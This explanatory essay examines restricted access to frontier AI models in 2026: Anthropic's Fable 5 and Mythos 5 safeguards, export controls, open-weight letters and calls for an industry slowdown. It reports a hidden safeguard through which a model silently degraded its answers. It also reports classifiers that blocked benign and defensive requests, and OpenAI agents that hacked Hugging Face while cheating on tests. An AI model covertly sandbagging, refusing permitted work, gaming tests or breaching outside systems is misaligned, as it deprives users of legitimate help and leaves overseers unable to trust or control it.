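On 9 June, Anthropic judged that its safeguards were ready, a week after calling such safeguards undeveloped. It released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, to its Glasswing partners. Fable 5's classifiers sent the weaker Opus 4.8 requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, which means training another model to imitate Fable's answers. Users would see a notice when this happened, which was in fewer than 5% of sessions in Anthropic's early data.

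A biologist could learn little from the 5% average, however, because Anthropic had decided to divert most requests about biology and chemistry. Its earlier models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a technical account of the model's testing and risks, explained the change. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological or chemical weapon, but found this much harder to judge than for earlier models. It also thought the unprotected model could significantly help a well-funded group. Anthropic accepted that the resulting block was too broad, and promised a small number of life-science researchers a version without it.

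Anthropic limited Fable 5 partly for reasons other than danger. It was unsure it had enough computing capacity, so it planned to include the model in its subscriptions only until 22 June and to charge separately after that. Business customers also had to let Anthropic keep their traffic for 30 days so that it could study attempts to get round the safeguards.

A further restriction, a hidden safeguard, caused much more anger. It was aimed at people building their own frontier models, for example those designing specialised AI chips or the systems that train a model across many machines. Fable 5 itself would still answer requests for help with this work, but less well. Critics often describe the safeguard as a defence against copying the model, but the distillation classifier, which Anthropic had announced openly, served that purpose. Anthropic had described the hidden safeguard in the system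 card, which runs to more than 300 pages. Willison (2026) drew attention to the passage on 10 June, highlighting the statement that the safeguard "will not be visible to the user".

According to the original text, which thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes at length, Anthropic could apply the safeguard by altering the user's request before the model processed it, adjusting the model's internal activity while it was answering, or applying a small amount of extra training. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations, but a researcher who received a poor answer could not tell whether the safeguard was responsible.

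Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards, though it said it was uncertain how serious the risk was. Unlike the cyber and biology classifiers, this safeguard was meant to slow AI development itself, and it applied to Anthropic's competitors. Howard, the fast.ai co-founder who had warned in 2023 that licensing would concentrate power, proposed the reverse. He wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that the laboratory with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else should be free to do so.

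Anthropic backed down almost immediately. Fortune reported that a spokesperson said on Wednesday 10 June that the company would make the safeguard visible. The next day, Willison (2026) collected the company's statements in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, including its apology for making "the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. The company said an invisible one could be narrower and let it launch sooner with few false alarms.

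On 11 June Anthropic rewrote the relevant parts of the system card. Requests to help build frontier models would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as cyber requests already did. Developers using the paid interface would receive a reason for the refusal. Anthropic apologised only for the secrecy and kept the restriction. Willison welcomed the change but thought it would have been much better to drop this kind of refusal.

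### The export-control directive of 12 June

The next day, three days after the launch, a far larger group lost access to both models when the US government used its powers over exports to ban foreign nationals from using them. The ban applied inside and outside the United States, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. To comply, Anthropic cut off all customers from both models, though its other models stayed available.

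American citizens thus lost access even though the directive did not apply to them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies to consider whether they need a way to check their users' nationality. Without such a check, a company that sells to the public can hardly obey an order of this kind except by shutting everyone out.

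The letter gave no details of the national security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards, but said what it had seen revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. The company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. It repeated that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set out in law, and said officials had not followed such a process here.

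Anthropic's safety staff cannot have taken Fable 5 off the market. The company had tested the safeguards for weeks with the US government, the British AISI and private firms. It had judged them good enough for a public launch and wanted to keep selling the model. The executive order signed ten days earlier did not require the suspension either, because its early-access scheme was voluntary.

The government lifted the directive on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after customers had been without it for nearly three weeks. Some reports give an earlier date, which conflicts with Anthropic's statement. Mythos 5 returned separately, to a set of American organisations.

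### OpenAI and Google restrict their newest models

OpenAI also released GPT‑5.6 as a limited preview that month, at the government's request rather than under a legal order. The agencies had until the beginning of August to design the voluntary scheme in Trump's executive order, so the government was asking for limited releases before the procedure was due.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that GPT‑6 Astra was its first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions. Two days later, OpenAI began giving the model to a limited set of organisations and said in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that paying ChatGPT subscribers and users of its programming interface would get access over the coming days.

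The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, according to The Free Press Journal, and OpenAI plans to relax its safeguards for more users through a programme called Daybreak. Most customers therefore waited only briefly for Astra but could not use its strongest cyber functions. Reuters reported that OpenAI later shelved the planned public release of a successor, GPT‑6.1 Astra.

Google announced its frontier model Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and, according to Business Today, also limited access at first. So by the autumn, all three companies had kept a new model, or part of one, from most of their customers.

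### From invited partners to applicants

Meanwhile, Anthropic was giving more people access to Mythos, at first only indirectly. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced on 21 August that business customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan could have Mythos 5 scan their code through a product called Claude Security. Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but cannot give the model their own instructions. Anthropic reasoned that most of the danger comes from malicious users steering a model, and that someone who receives only a repair has little to misuse. It was also working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into their products on the same principle.

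At the same time, Anthropic set aside another $35 million for open-source security, nearly nine times the $4 million it had donated in April. The new funding was in credits for using Claude, while the April money had been direct donations. Anthropic planned to start with a few large grants to organisations that help maintainers, so individual projects would benefit mostly through those organisations.

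Anthropic kept the division between a public and a restricted model in its next version. On 1 September it made Fable 5.1 generally available and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

On 6 October Anthropic opened direct use of Mythos to applicants by expanding its Cyber Verification Program, a trusted-access programme that had covered only its Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels of access, all including Mythos 5.1 and the later Mythos 5.2.

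| Level | Permitted work | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks and writing attack code | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, though reviews are taking longer |
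| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Independent researchers and open-source maintainers can now apply to use a Mythos model for defensive work, six months after Anthropic first gave Apple and Microsoft access to one. Applicants need a paid plan and a government-issued photo ID, and Anthropic may ask for a live selfie. Organisations must confirm that they meet security standards, which become stricter on 15 December 2026. Anthropic aims to decide within two days, and rejected applicants can reapply after a week.

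The offensive functions remain much harder to access. Individuals cannot apply for them, but small testing firms can. A small firm without a recognised credential, such as an accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a flaw, must have been registered for at least a year, employ two testers with professional certificates and provide evidence of recent work. The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access, the level to which Anthropic moved the existing Glasswing partners.

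Anthropic also controls what approved users may sell. A security firm needs separate permission to use Mythos on behalf of clients, and Anthropic is not yet accepting applications for products that let customers give the model instructions directly. It can narrow or withdraw anyone's access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Anthropic chose the first partners itself in April. By October it had published conditions for other applicants, but it still judged the applications alone, except at the highest level.

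## The case that restricted access favours large corporations

By October 2026 a freelance security researcher could apply to use Mythos for defensive work, but JPMorganChase had been using it since the spring. Most people who object to that gap rely on some version of this argument:

1. The newest models give their users an advantage that nobody can match with older or filtered ones.
2. The companies and officials who pick the users mostly pick organisations that are already large, and usually American.
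3. By the time a capability reaches everyone else, the chosen users have something better, so the advantage lasts.
4. Other measures would protect the public about as well without concentrating power.

Critics of restricted access conclude that it strengthens large corporations at everyone else's expense, and that safety does not justify it. This could be true even if everyone acted in good faith. But the conclusion depends on the claim about other measures, because a defender of Project Glasswing can admit that it favoured large companies and still think it was justified.

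### Security researchers and small firms

A solo developer who builds software with Claude made this case most bluntly in *The Gate and the Alembic* (2026), a blog post from the week of the Mythos announcement. The developer accepted that the model sounded dangerous but objected to the choice of partners, arguing that these companies could now look for flaws in competitors' products, secure their own systems while others could not, and build on abilities that the rest of the market might not see for months or years. Two of the launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security services, so a small firm offering similar services did face rivals with a better tool.

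Defenders of Glasswing reply that fixing widely used software also protects people who were never on the list. A dental practice that runs Windows is safer once Microsoft fixes a flaw and the practice installs the update. Apart from open-source projects, the most widely used code tends to belong to large companies, so a list drawn up to protect such code will favour them. This is a good answer for a small firm worried about the software it buys, but these fixes don't protect code the firm wrote itself or help a security company that makes its living by finding flaws.

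The developer also attacked the assumption that big organisations are trustworthy. By the developer's count, JPMorganChase has paid more than $39 billion in fines since 2000. Wells Fargo, where the developer used to work, had the usual oversight boards and still defrauded its customers with fake accounts. One dishonest employee at any of fifty organisations could misuse Mythos. That is a fair reason to distrust the partner list but not to lengthen it, since every new organisation brings more employees. It is also a reason to judge small firms by the same standards as banks, and Anthropic moved some way towards that in October when it published conditions for applicants.

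Mehmet Yilmaz made a more careful argument in his open letter under the name cablepull, where he wrote that "Who gets it is not a safety mechanism." He argued that choosing respectable customers controls where a model goes but doesn't show whether it will stay within its limits when working alone for long periods. He wanted outside teams to attack the safeguards under test rules published before the results. He also applied Anthropic's own standard to Glasswing. In the document that sets out Claude's values, Anthropic asks the model to require "a very high bar of justification" before it helps to concentrate power, and Yilmaz thought a company could not certify for itself that Glasswing had cleared that bar.

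Part of this argument does not apply to Glasswing, because Anthropic had presented it as a head start for defenders, which a shorter list of users can provide even if the model's own limits are imperfect. But events in July supported Yilmaz's distinction. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, while trying to cheat on OpenAI's internal tests. Restricting which customers may use a model could not have prevented this attack, because it began inside the laboratory.

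The solo developer predicted a "capability treadmill", on which the public always gets a good model and companies with enterprise contracts always have a better one. This has proved right about hacking skills but wrong about most other uses. Everyone else could buy Fable 5 on the day Anthropic's partners got Mythos 5, so a novelist or an accountant was no worse off than Microsoft. Testers who break into systems to check their security were at a disadvantage, and remained so when the next version came out. Open models may shorten the gap. The developer cited an estimate by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, that open models would match Mythos at finding flaws within about six months. Even if Stamos is right, each new restricted model would give its users another six-month lead, which is a long time in computer security.

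### AI researchers and the hidden safeguard

Researchers who build AI models objected that Fable 5's hidden safeguard threatened their results as well as their access. Someone who tests a new training method with an assistant that Anthropic has secretly weakened may wrongly blame the method for poor results. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports that researchers also complained about paying for a model that did not do what they expected. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, called the practice "shockingly hostile".

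Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, objected that the model would corrupt its answers "purely to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's own goals". The system card passage he quoted gives some support to that suspicion. In it, Anthropic gave safety reasons but also noted that its terms of service already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models. The safeguard therefore served a safety purpose and enforced a rule against competition, and outsiders could not tell how much weight Anthropic gave to each.

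It is less clear that the safeguard favoured large firms over small ones. Few small groups can afford the kind of work that Anthropic said it was targeting, so if the safeguard had worked as intended, it would mainly have hurt Anthropic's well-funded rivals. But Engadget reported that it also affected routine tasks such as debugging AI code, which students and small laboratories do every day. Because the safeguard was invisible, nobody outside Anthropic could count how often that happened.

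Andy Konwinski, who co-founded the data company Databricks, saw the episode as a symptom of a wider problem. He worries that a handful of companies now decide who may work at the frontier and which lines of research are permissible. He wrote of Anthropic's hidden safeguard, "The problem is that they assumed the decision was theirs to make." Konwinski agrees that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and he considers many of the companies' leaders thoughtful and serious, but he does not think good intentions are an adequate form of governance.

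He supports this with the history of the internet. He argues that telecommunications and computing companies had every incentive to close it, but it stayed open because people such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee designed it so that anyone could build on it without asking, and entire industries followed. He also argues that openness makes technology safer, pointing to medicine, aviation and engineering, which advanced because talented people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. If AI might endanger humanity, he says, more of the best researchers should be studying the most advanced systems, yet universities can hardly get access to them.

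Konwinski's examples of aviation and medicine support access for researchers better than access for everyone, because both fields combine open scrutiny with restricted use. Investigators publish what they learn from crashes, but nobody may fly passengers without a licence, and doctors control drugs that researchers study freely. Konwinski's own proposal is similar. He rejects "openness at all costs" and wants a research commons that would use public and philanthropic money to give scientists from universities and industry the computing power and models they need to work at the frontier. He admits that it could not match the budgets of the largest laboratories. Someone would also have to decide who may join, although a publicly funded body could at least publish its criteria and hear appeals.

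### Customers who met the filters

Fable 5's safeguard classifiers affected ordinary users. The Tunisian site Noqta (2026) reported that the model had diverted a researcher who typed only "Hello" and an immunologist who used the word "cancer". These anecdotes are weak evidence, because Noqta described the diversions as silent, whereas Anthropic's cyber and biology classifiers notified users. The immunologist's story does fit Anthropic's admission that its biology block was too broad.

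Hugging Face had a more serious complaint. When OpenAI's models attacked it in July, its staff first tried to analyse the attack with Fable 5, which has safeguards meant to hinder attackers. Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, told CNBC that this failed because the safeguards couldn't detect that the company was defending itself. The company switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and contained the attack "very quickly", according to the CNBC report, which Formosa Deportiva republished as *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*.

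Anthropic's remedy for such cases is to verify defenders in advance, but in July its trusted-access programme did not yet cover the Mythos models. It now aims to answer applications within two days, which would still be too slow for a company that applies only once an attack has begun. Hugging Face coped because it knew how to run an open model. A hospital or a small manufacturer probably could not have done the same, and these organisations most need help with security.

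Niels Provos, a security researcher, had already drawn a similar lesson from the sudden loss of Fable 5 in June. According to Noqta, he argued that people who run open-weight models on their own machines can keep the same version, record all of the model's reasoning for later audits, and continue working whatever a government orders.

### Allied countries

For people outside the United States, access depends on a foreign government as well as a foreign company. In *Cut Off*, AI policy writer Anton Leicht describes people in allied capitals scrolling down Anthropic's April announcement and finding only American corporations. He accepts that the company had genuine security reasons for limiting access, but he expects it to stay narrow even where those reasons no longer apply.

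Leicht's main explanation is the cost of computing. Microsoft could sell one more software licence at almost no cost, so it wanted customers everywhere. Each additional user of a frontier model takes up chips, so a developer that is short of them has less reason to seek customers in Lisbon or Seoul. Developers also fear distillation, which Leicht thinks will lead them to check identities more strictly and set conditions based on geopolitics. Once American officials help to decide who gets a model, they can also use that power to extract concessions in trade disputes unrelated to AI.

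Leicht argues that falling prices will not solve the problem of unequal access. In Leicht's view, everyone will soon be able to afford what Mythos can do, but not what its successor can do. The newest capabilities have become more expensive over time, and a company or country with rivals needs the best model available, because last year's will not keep up with its rivals' models.

After Anthropic's June expansion, its list no longer looked purely American, which contradicted part of Leicht's account. But the export-control directive soon shut foreigners out of Mythos 5, which was later restored to a set of American organisations. This supports Leicht's view that foreigners' access is precarious. It also supports his view that safety-minded companies are not the main culprits, since the government cut off access after Anthropic had widened it.

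Leicht wants allies to offer computing capacity in exchange for access. A country would promise an American company cheap energy for a data centre, and the company would guarantee that the country could always use its newest models. If the company broke the contract, it would lose the electricity supply for an expensive data centre. If Washington ordered it to break the contract, the companies that had invested would lobby angrily against the order. The prospect of that lobbying might discourage officials from issuing the order, but it could not protect a customer once the order was issued. In June Anthropic publicly disagreed with the directive but obeyed it. The bargain is also open only to countries with energy or money to offer.

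### Resilience in place of restriction

Complaints about who benefited from restricting access would be much weaker if nothing else could have protected the public. *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), published by the Stimson Center, an American foreign-policy think tank, argued that making computer systems harder to attack would be a better measure. It cited the researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by six to nine months, and inferred that anyone would be able to download something as dangerous as Mythos within a year. On this view, keeping the model from attackers only postpones the problem, and working on access rules takes up time that officials could have spent preparing for it.

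The Stimson Center pointed out that Mythos is far better at finding flaws than organisations are at repairing them. Software maintainers already struggle to keep up with vulnerability reports, and many more will make this worse unless somebody pays for faster repairs. Meanwhile, the Trump administration had proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American networks.

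The budget figure is strong evidence that the government neglected resilience, but not that restricting Mythos caused the neglect. Governments can build resilience while access is restricted. Glasswing used the period of restriction to find and repair flaws, and Anthropic gave money to open-source security groups. The Stimson Center conceded that a temporary restriction "may have been the right choice" for the first model of its kind. It therefore disagrees with Anthropic about what should come after the restriction, and warns that less scrupulous companies could later use the precedent to control who may use AI and what answers they get.

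It also thought that export controls might drive other countries towards Chinese AI. A group of US senators made a similar complaint to the administration in a letter that a Senate office published in August. They accepted that frontier models could help hackers and foreign spies, but wrote that the government's "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" gave customers more reason to adopt open-weight models from China. Restrictions may partly defeat their purpose if they push users towards models that nobody can monitor or withdraw.

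### The Open Weights letter

Small firms joined together in July 2026 to oppose a broad ban on Chinese AI models. That month the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 Sol on coding tests. Reports followed that the Trump administration might ban Chinese models, though a White House official dismissed them as baseless speculation. On 22 July about 200 start-ups, organised as the Little Tech Association, asked the government to use narrow safeguards instead. The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back* quoted Suhail Doshi, a member of the association, as saying, "There'll be hundreds of companies that instantly die." He added that the survivors would all have to spend their money on Anthropic.

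Doshi stands to benefit from cheap models, and his figure of "hundreds" is a guess, but his reasoning does not depend on the number. A founder who can download a capable model for free has an alternative to Anthropic's prices and conditions, and a ban would remove some of the best alternatives.

Two days later, 25 much better-known companies and organisations made a broader case in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They presented open weights as a way for start-ups, universities and public bodies to build on advanced models without training their own or paying frontier-model prices for every task. They also argued that competition stops the gains from AI being "concentrated in a few hands", and that customers who hold the weights cannot be locked in to one provider.

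They admitted that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They asked policymakers to provide more computing power for start-ups and researchers, fund shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defended lawful distillation as a normal technique.

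Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta signed at the start. OpenAI and Google joined within days, which left Anthropic the only frontier laboratory that had declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). By 3 August there were more than 270 signatories, including eight of the eleven outside partners Anthropic had named when it launched Glasswing: Amazon, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks.

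| Company | Named Glasswing partner in April | Signed the letter | Commercial position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Yes | Yes | Sells the chips that run open and closed models |
| Microsoft, Amazon | Yes | Yes | Rent out computing power |
| Google | Yes | Yes, after a few days | Sells closed models and rents out computing power |
| OpenAI | No | Yes, after a few days | Sells mainly closed models |
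| Replit, a software company | No | Yes | Builds its product on other companies' models |
| Anthropic | Runs the project | No | Sells closed models |

The companies that small developers accused of receiving special treatment in April were arguing against the concentration of AI in July, so this does not look like a contest between small developers and large firms. These companies could take that position because open weights would cost most of them little and might earn them a great deal. Forlini noted that more models mean more customers for Nvidia's chips, which matters because Nvidia's biggest customers, including OpenAI, are designing chips of their own. Replit hopes for lower prices. OpenAI may simply have wanted to keep the government from deciding which models companies can sell.

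Signing the letter also committed the companies to little. None of them promised to publish a model, and they did not ask Anthropic to release Mythos or admit more organisations to Glasswing. The letter is therefore poor evidence that large companies oppose restricted access, although they clearly oppose a ban on open models. The Little Tech letter is better evidence of what small firms want, but Y Combinator, one of Silicon Valley's best-known investors in start-ups, signed both letters.

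Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on Anthropic's website on 27 July. He said that the company had never called for a ban on open weights and that one would not work, because criminals "are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and agreed that they increase competition, at least for some uses. But he did not accept that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a biological weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. He therefore wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with less capable ones exempt.

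His biological example answers the letter's general claim about defenders well, which its signatories had supported mainly with software examples. But the tests he proposes would be harder on developers of open models. If a closed model fails, its developer can add a classifier and try again, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Users can remove a classifier from an open model, so its developer cannot rely on that remedy and might have to keep the weights private. Amodei hopes that new training methods will make open weights safer. Until they do, applying the same tests to both would probably leave more closed models than open ones on the market. He also wants to keep advanced chips out of China and stop large-scale distillation, and either policy could deprive American start-ups of cheap Chinese models even without a ban on those models.

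Some critics side with neither Anthropic nor the signatories. Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (2026) points out that Nvidia dominates the market for advanced AI chips, that Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead the market for renting computing power, and that all four are signatories. A start-up that switches from Anthropic to Kimi K3 will probably still pay at least one of these companies if it serves the model to many customers.

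Amodei conceded in August that AI naturally tends to concentrate economic power because training and running powerful models takes so much computing, and that open models only partly solve this, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). He denied that this would leave only one or a few companies. The signatories' request for public support with computing power addresses the problem, as does Konwinski's research commons. Truthout objects that such spending would use public money to build markets for privately owned technology, and would prefer workers and communities to govern the infrastructure.

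## The case that safety warnings serve the companies that issue them

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the AI industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon said they agreed. Critics pointed out that these men ran companies with a lead to protect, and that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. They revived the charge of regulatory capture that others had been making since 2023, arguing that leading AI companies exaggerate the danger to get governments to pass rules that hold everyone else back.

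An executive's motives are hard to check, but outsiders can work out what his proposals would do to his competitors.

### How a rule can help a company that has to obey it

Much of the cost of obeying a safety rule does not depend on a company's size. A risk report takes roughly the same number of engineers and lawyers to write whether the model has ten thousand customers or ten million. The table uses invented figures for three imaginary companies and assumes that a rule costs each company it covers $20 million a year.

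| Imaginary company | Annual revenue | Cost if the rule binds everyone | Cost if the rule exempts companies below $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $20 billion | 0.1% of revenue | 0.1% of revenue |
| Medium | $600 million | 3.3% of revenue | 3.3% of revenue |
| Small | $100 million | 20% of revenue | Nothing |

Suppose the rule binds everyone and the small company closes. If half of its sales, $50 million a year, go to the large company, the large company gains from the rule as long as serving the new customers costs it less than $30 million. That gives it a reason to support the rule, whether the rule is badly needed or does nothing for safety. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* compares the situation to the alliance of "bootleggers and Baptists", in which Baptists wanted to ban alcohol sales on moral grounds and bootleggers got rich from the ban.

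An exemption for small companies removes most of that gain, but it doesn't help the medium-sized company. A growing company also has to pay $20 million in the year it outgrows the exemption.

Large companies could also profit from a rule that slows all of them down. Each spends heavily on training because the others do, so a shared slowdown would let each spend less without falling behind. Exempting small firms would not remove this benefit, because it comes from restraint among the large ones. The American Conservative cites Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, who proposed government-backed trade associations during the Great Depression to keep prices high. His plan covered only firms with at least 50 employees. Swope wanted to control prices, which Amodei has not proposed, but customers can also lose when companies agree to improve their products more slowly.

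### The call to pace the frontier

Employees of the leading companies had asked for a slowdown before Amodei did. On 28 July 2026, with support from two AI policy non-profits, they published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which drew more than 1,300 signatures, according to Truthout. The signatories warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, after which progress could become too fast for anyone to understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to slow development before competition made that impossible.

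The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want America to Outsource Its Sovereignty*, a hostile article, listed Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. It predicted that the signatories would fill any committee that set the pace, since they know the technology and people who disagreed would not want to join. That is a guess, but few people outside the companies have the experience to serve on such a committee.

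On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, which had drastically sped up progress since the summer. The second was the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers).

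Amodei thought that earlier calls for a pause, in 2023, had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Now, he argued, an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators continuing access. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
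2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

He wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Sceptics can cite this as a plain statement that the plan would keep the leaders ahead. But any plan that depends on companies agreeing has to offer them some such assurance, since they would not join one that ruined them.

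Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, followed on 30 November with an outline for legislation. By then Anthropic had listed its shares on the stock market, and the Democrats, who had promised to regulate AI, were about to take control of Congress. He set out five principles, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes in detail:

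1. Companies assess the risks each time they begin to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test the models. The government can block a release, and also training or internal use.
3. Every frontier company accepts embedded evaluators.
4. A "speed limit" prevents AI from building its own successors without human involvement. A much more capable model would have to wait before it could help develop the next one.
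5. The law limits how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei suggested that the wait in the fourth principle last 60 to 90 days and that a qualified agency be able to extend it. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that, for the fifth, he wanted such an agency to set capability thresholds that a company could not pass without matching improvements in safety. He did not say what the thresholds should be, although they would determine which companies the rule held back.

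One part of Amodei's plan would certainly hurt Anthropic's cheaper Chinese competitors. He again called for chip export controls and a crackdown on distillation, and also wanted to stop China from renting computing power abroad. He says these measures would let America slow down without losing its lead to an authoritarian state. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, accused him of trying to curb China's development through "regulatory monopolies", which can be true even if his own explanation is too.

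### Sacks's reply and what slowing down costs

David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, answered the first essay within a day. "People may be surprised by my response: go ahead," he wrote on X (quoted in Townhall, 2026). He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI were alone at the frontier, so they could slow its advance without a new regulator or an antitrust exemption. He said they also had selfish reasons to slow down, because a damaging cyberattack by one of their models could bring huge compensation claims, and customers would pay for reliability after the Hugging Face attack. Slowing down would also earn them goodwill, but if they did not, Sacks said, everyone would know that they had been seeking regulatory capture or playing an election-season trick.

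Sacks is right that a company can postpone its own model whenever it likes. But *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that US antitrust law may treat a joint slowdown by competitors as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. He therefore needed government help for the second of his three steps, but not to slow Anthropic down.

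Amodei argues for a law on the grounds that one company that refuses to cooperate can endanger everyone. Sacks's claim about a duopoly would weaken that argument if it were true, because two companies can watch each other fairly easily. But the duopoly claim did not hold up well. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that Google said the last one led a ranking of coding agents. If only Anthropic and OpenAI had slowed down, Google could have overtaken them.

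Sacks's challenge was still fair in mid-September. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* observed that none of the companies that backed Amodei had named a model it would delay. Vice President Vance said the sudden appetite for regulation came across as "a bit of a Trojan horse".

Anthropic gave a partial answer in November. It had postponed pretraining, the stage in which a new model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that the company had moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. It was also testing a 14-day wait before using a new model that advances the frontier to help improve later ones.

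Amodei called the delay of at least six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is a real sacrifice if Anthropic would otherwise have been ready in November, which outsiders can't confirm. The 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest period he wants Congress to impose, and Diario TI notes that he presented these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Even so, Sacks had said a voluntary slowdown would count in the companies' favour, so by his standard Anthropic deserves some credit.

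Anthropic's shares rose about 9% on the day of the second essay, according to a CNBC report cited by Gupta in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. Investors may have seen the slowdown as good for Anthropic, but they may instead have been reacting to the essay's disclosure that the company was replacing outside software with programs it had built with Claude's help. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell the same day, Mynavi News reports.

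A slowdown by the whole American industry might hurt its leading companies less than they fear. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back their new models, Chinese developers would have less to copy, so the gap might stay the same or even grow. American companies would lose some revenue, but not necessarily to Chinese ones. If this is right, Amodei's plan is more practical than its opponents say, and also less of a sacrifice for Anthropic.

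### Hype, share prices and sincere belief

The investor Michael Burry, famous for predicting the American mortgage crisis of 2008, called the appeals for a slowdown "self-serving". Dnews' *Οικονομικά συμφέροντα πίσω από τις εκκλήσεις για φρένο στην AI;* lists his four reasons:

- Chatbots will not turn into human-level AI, so there is nothing to slow down.
- Competitors are catching up quickly, and a slowdown favours whoever is ahead.
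- Companies that plan to sell shares need publicity, and claiming to be dangerously powerful is one way to get it.
- Companies can present a slowdown that they cannot avoid as a deliberate choice.

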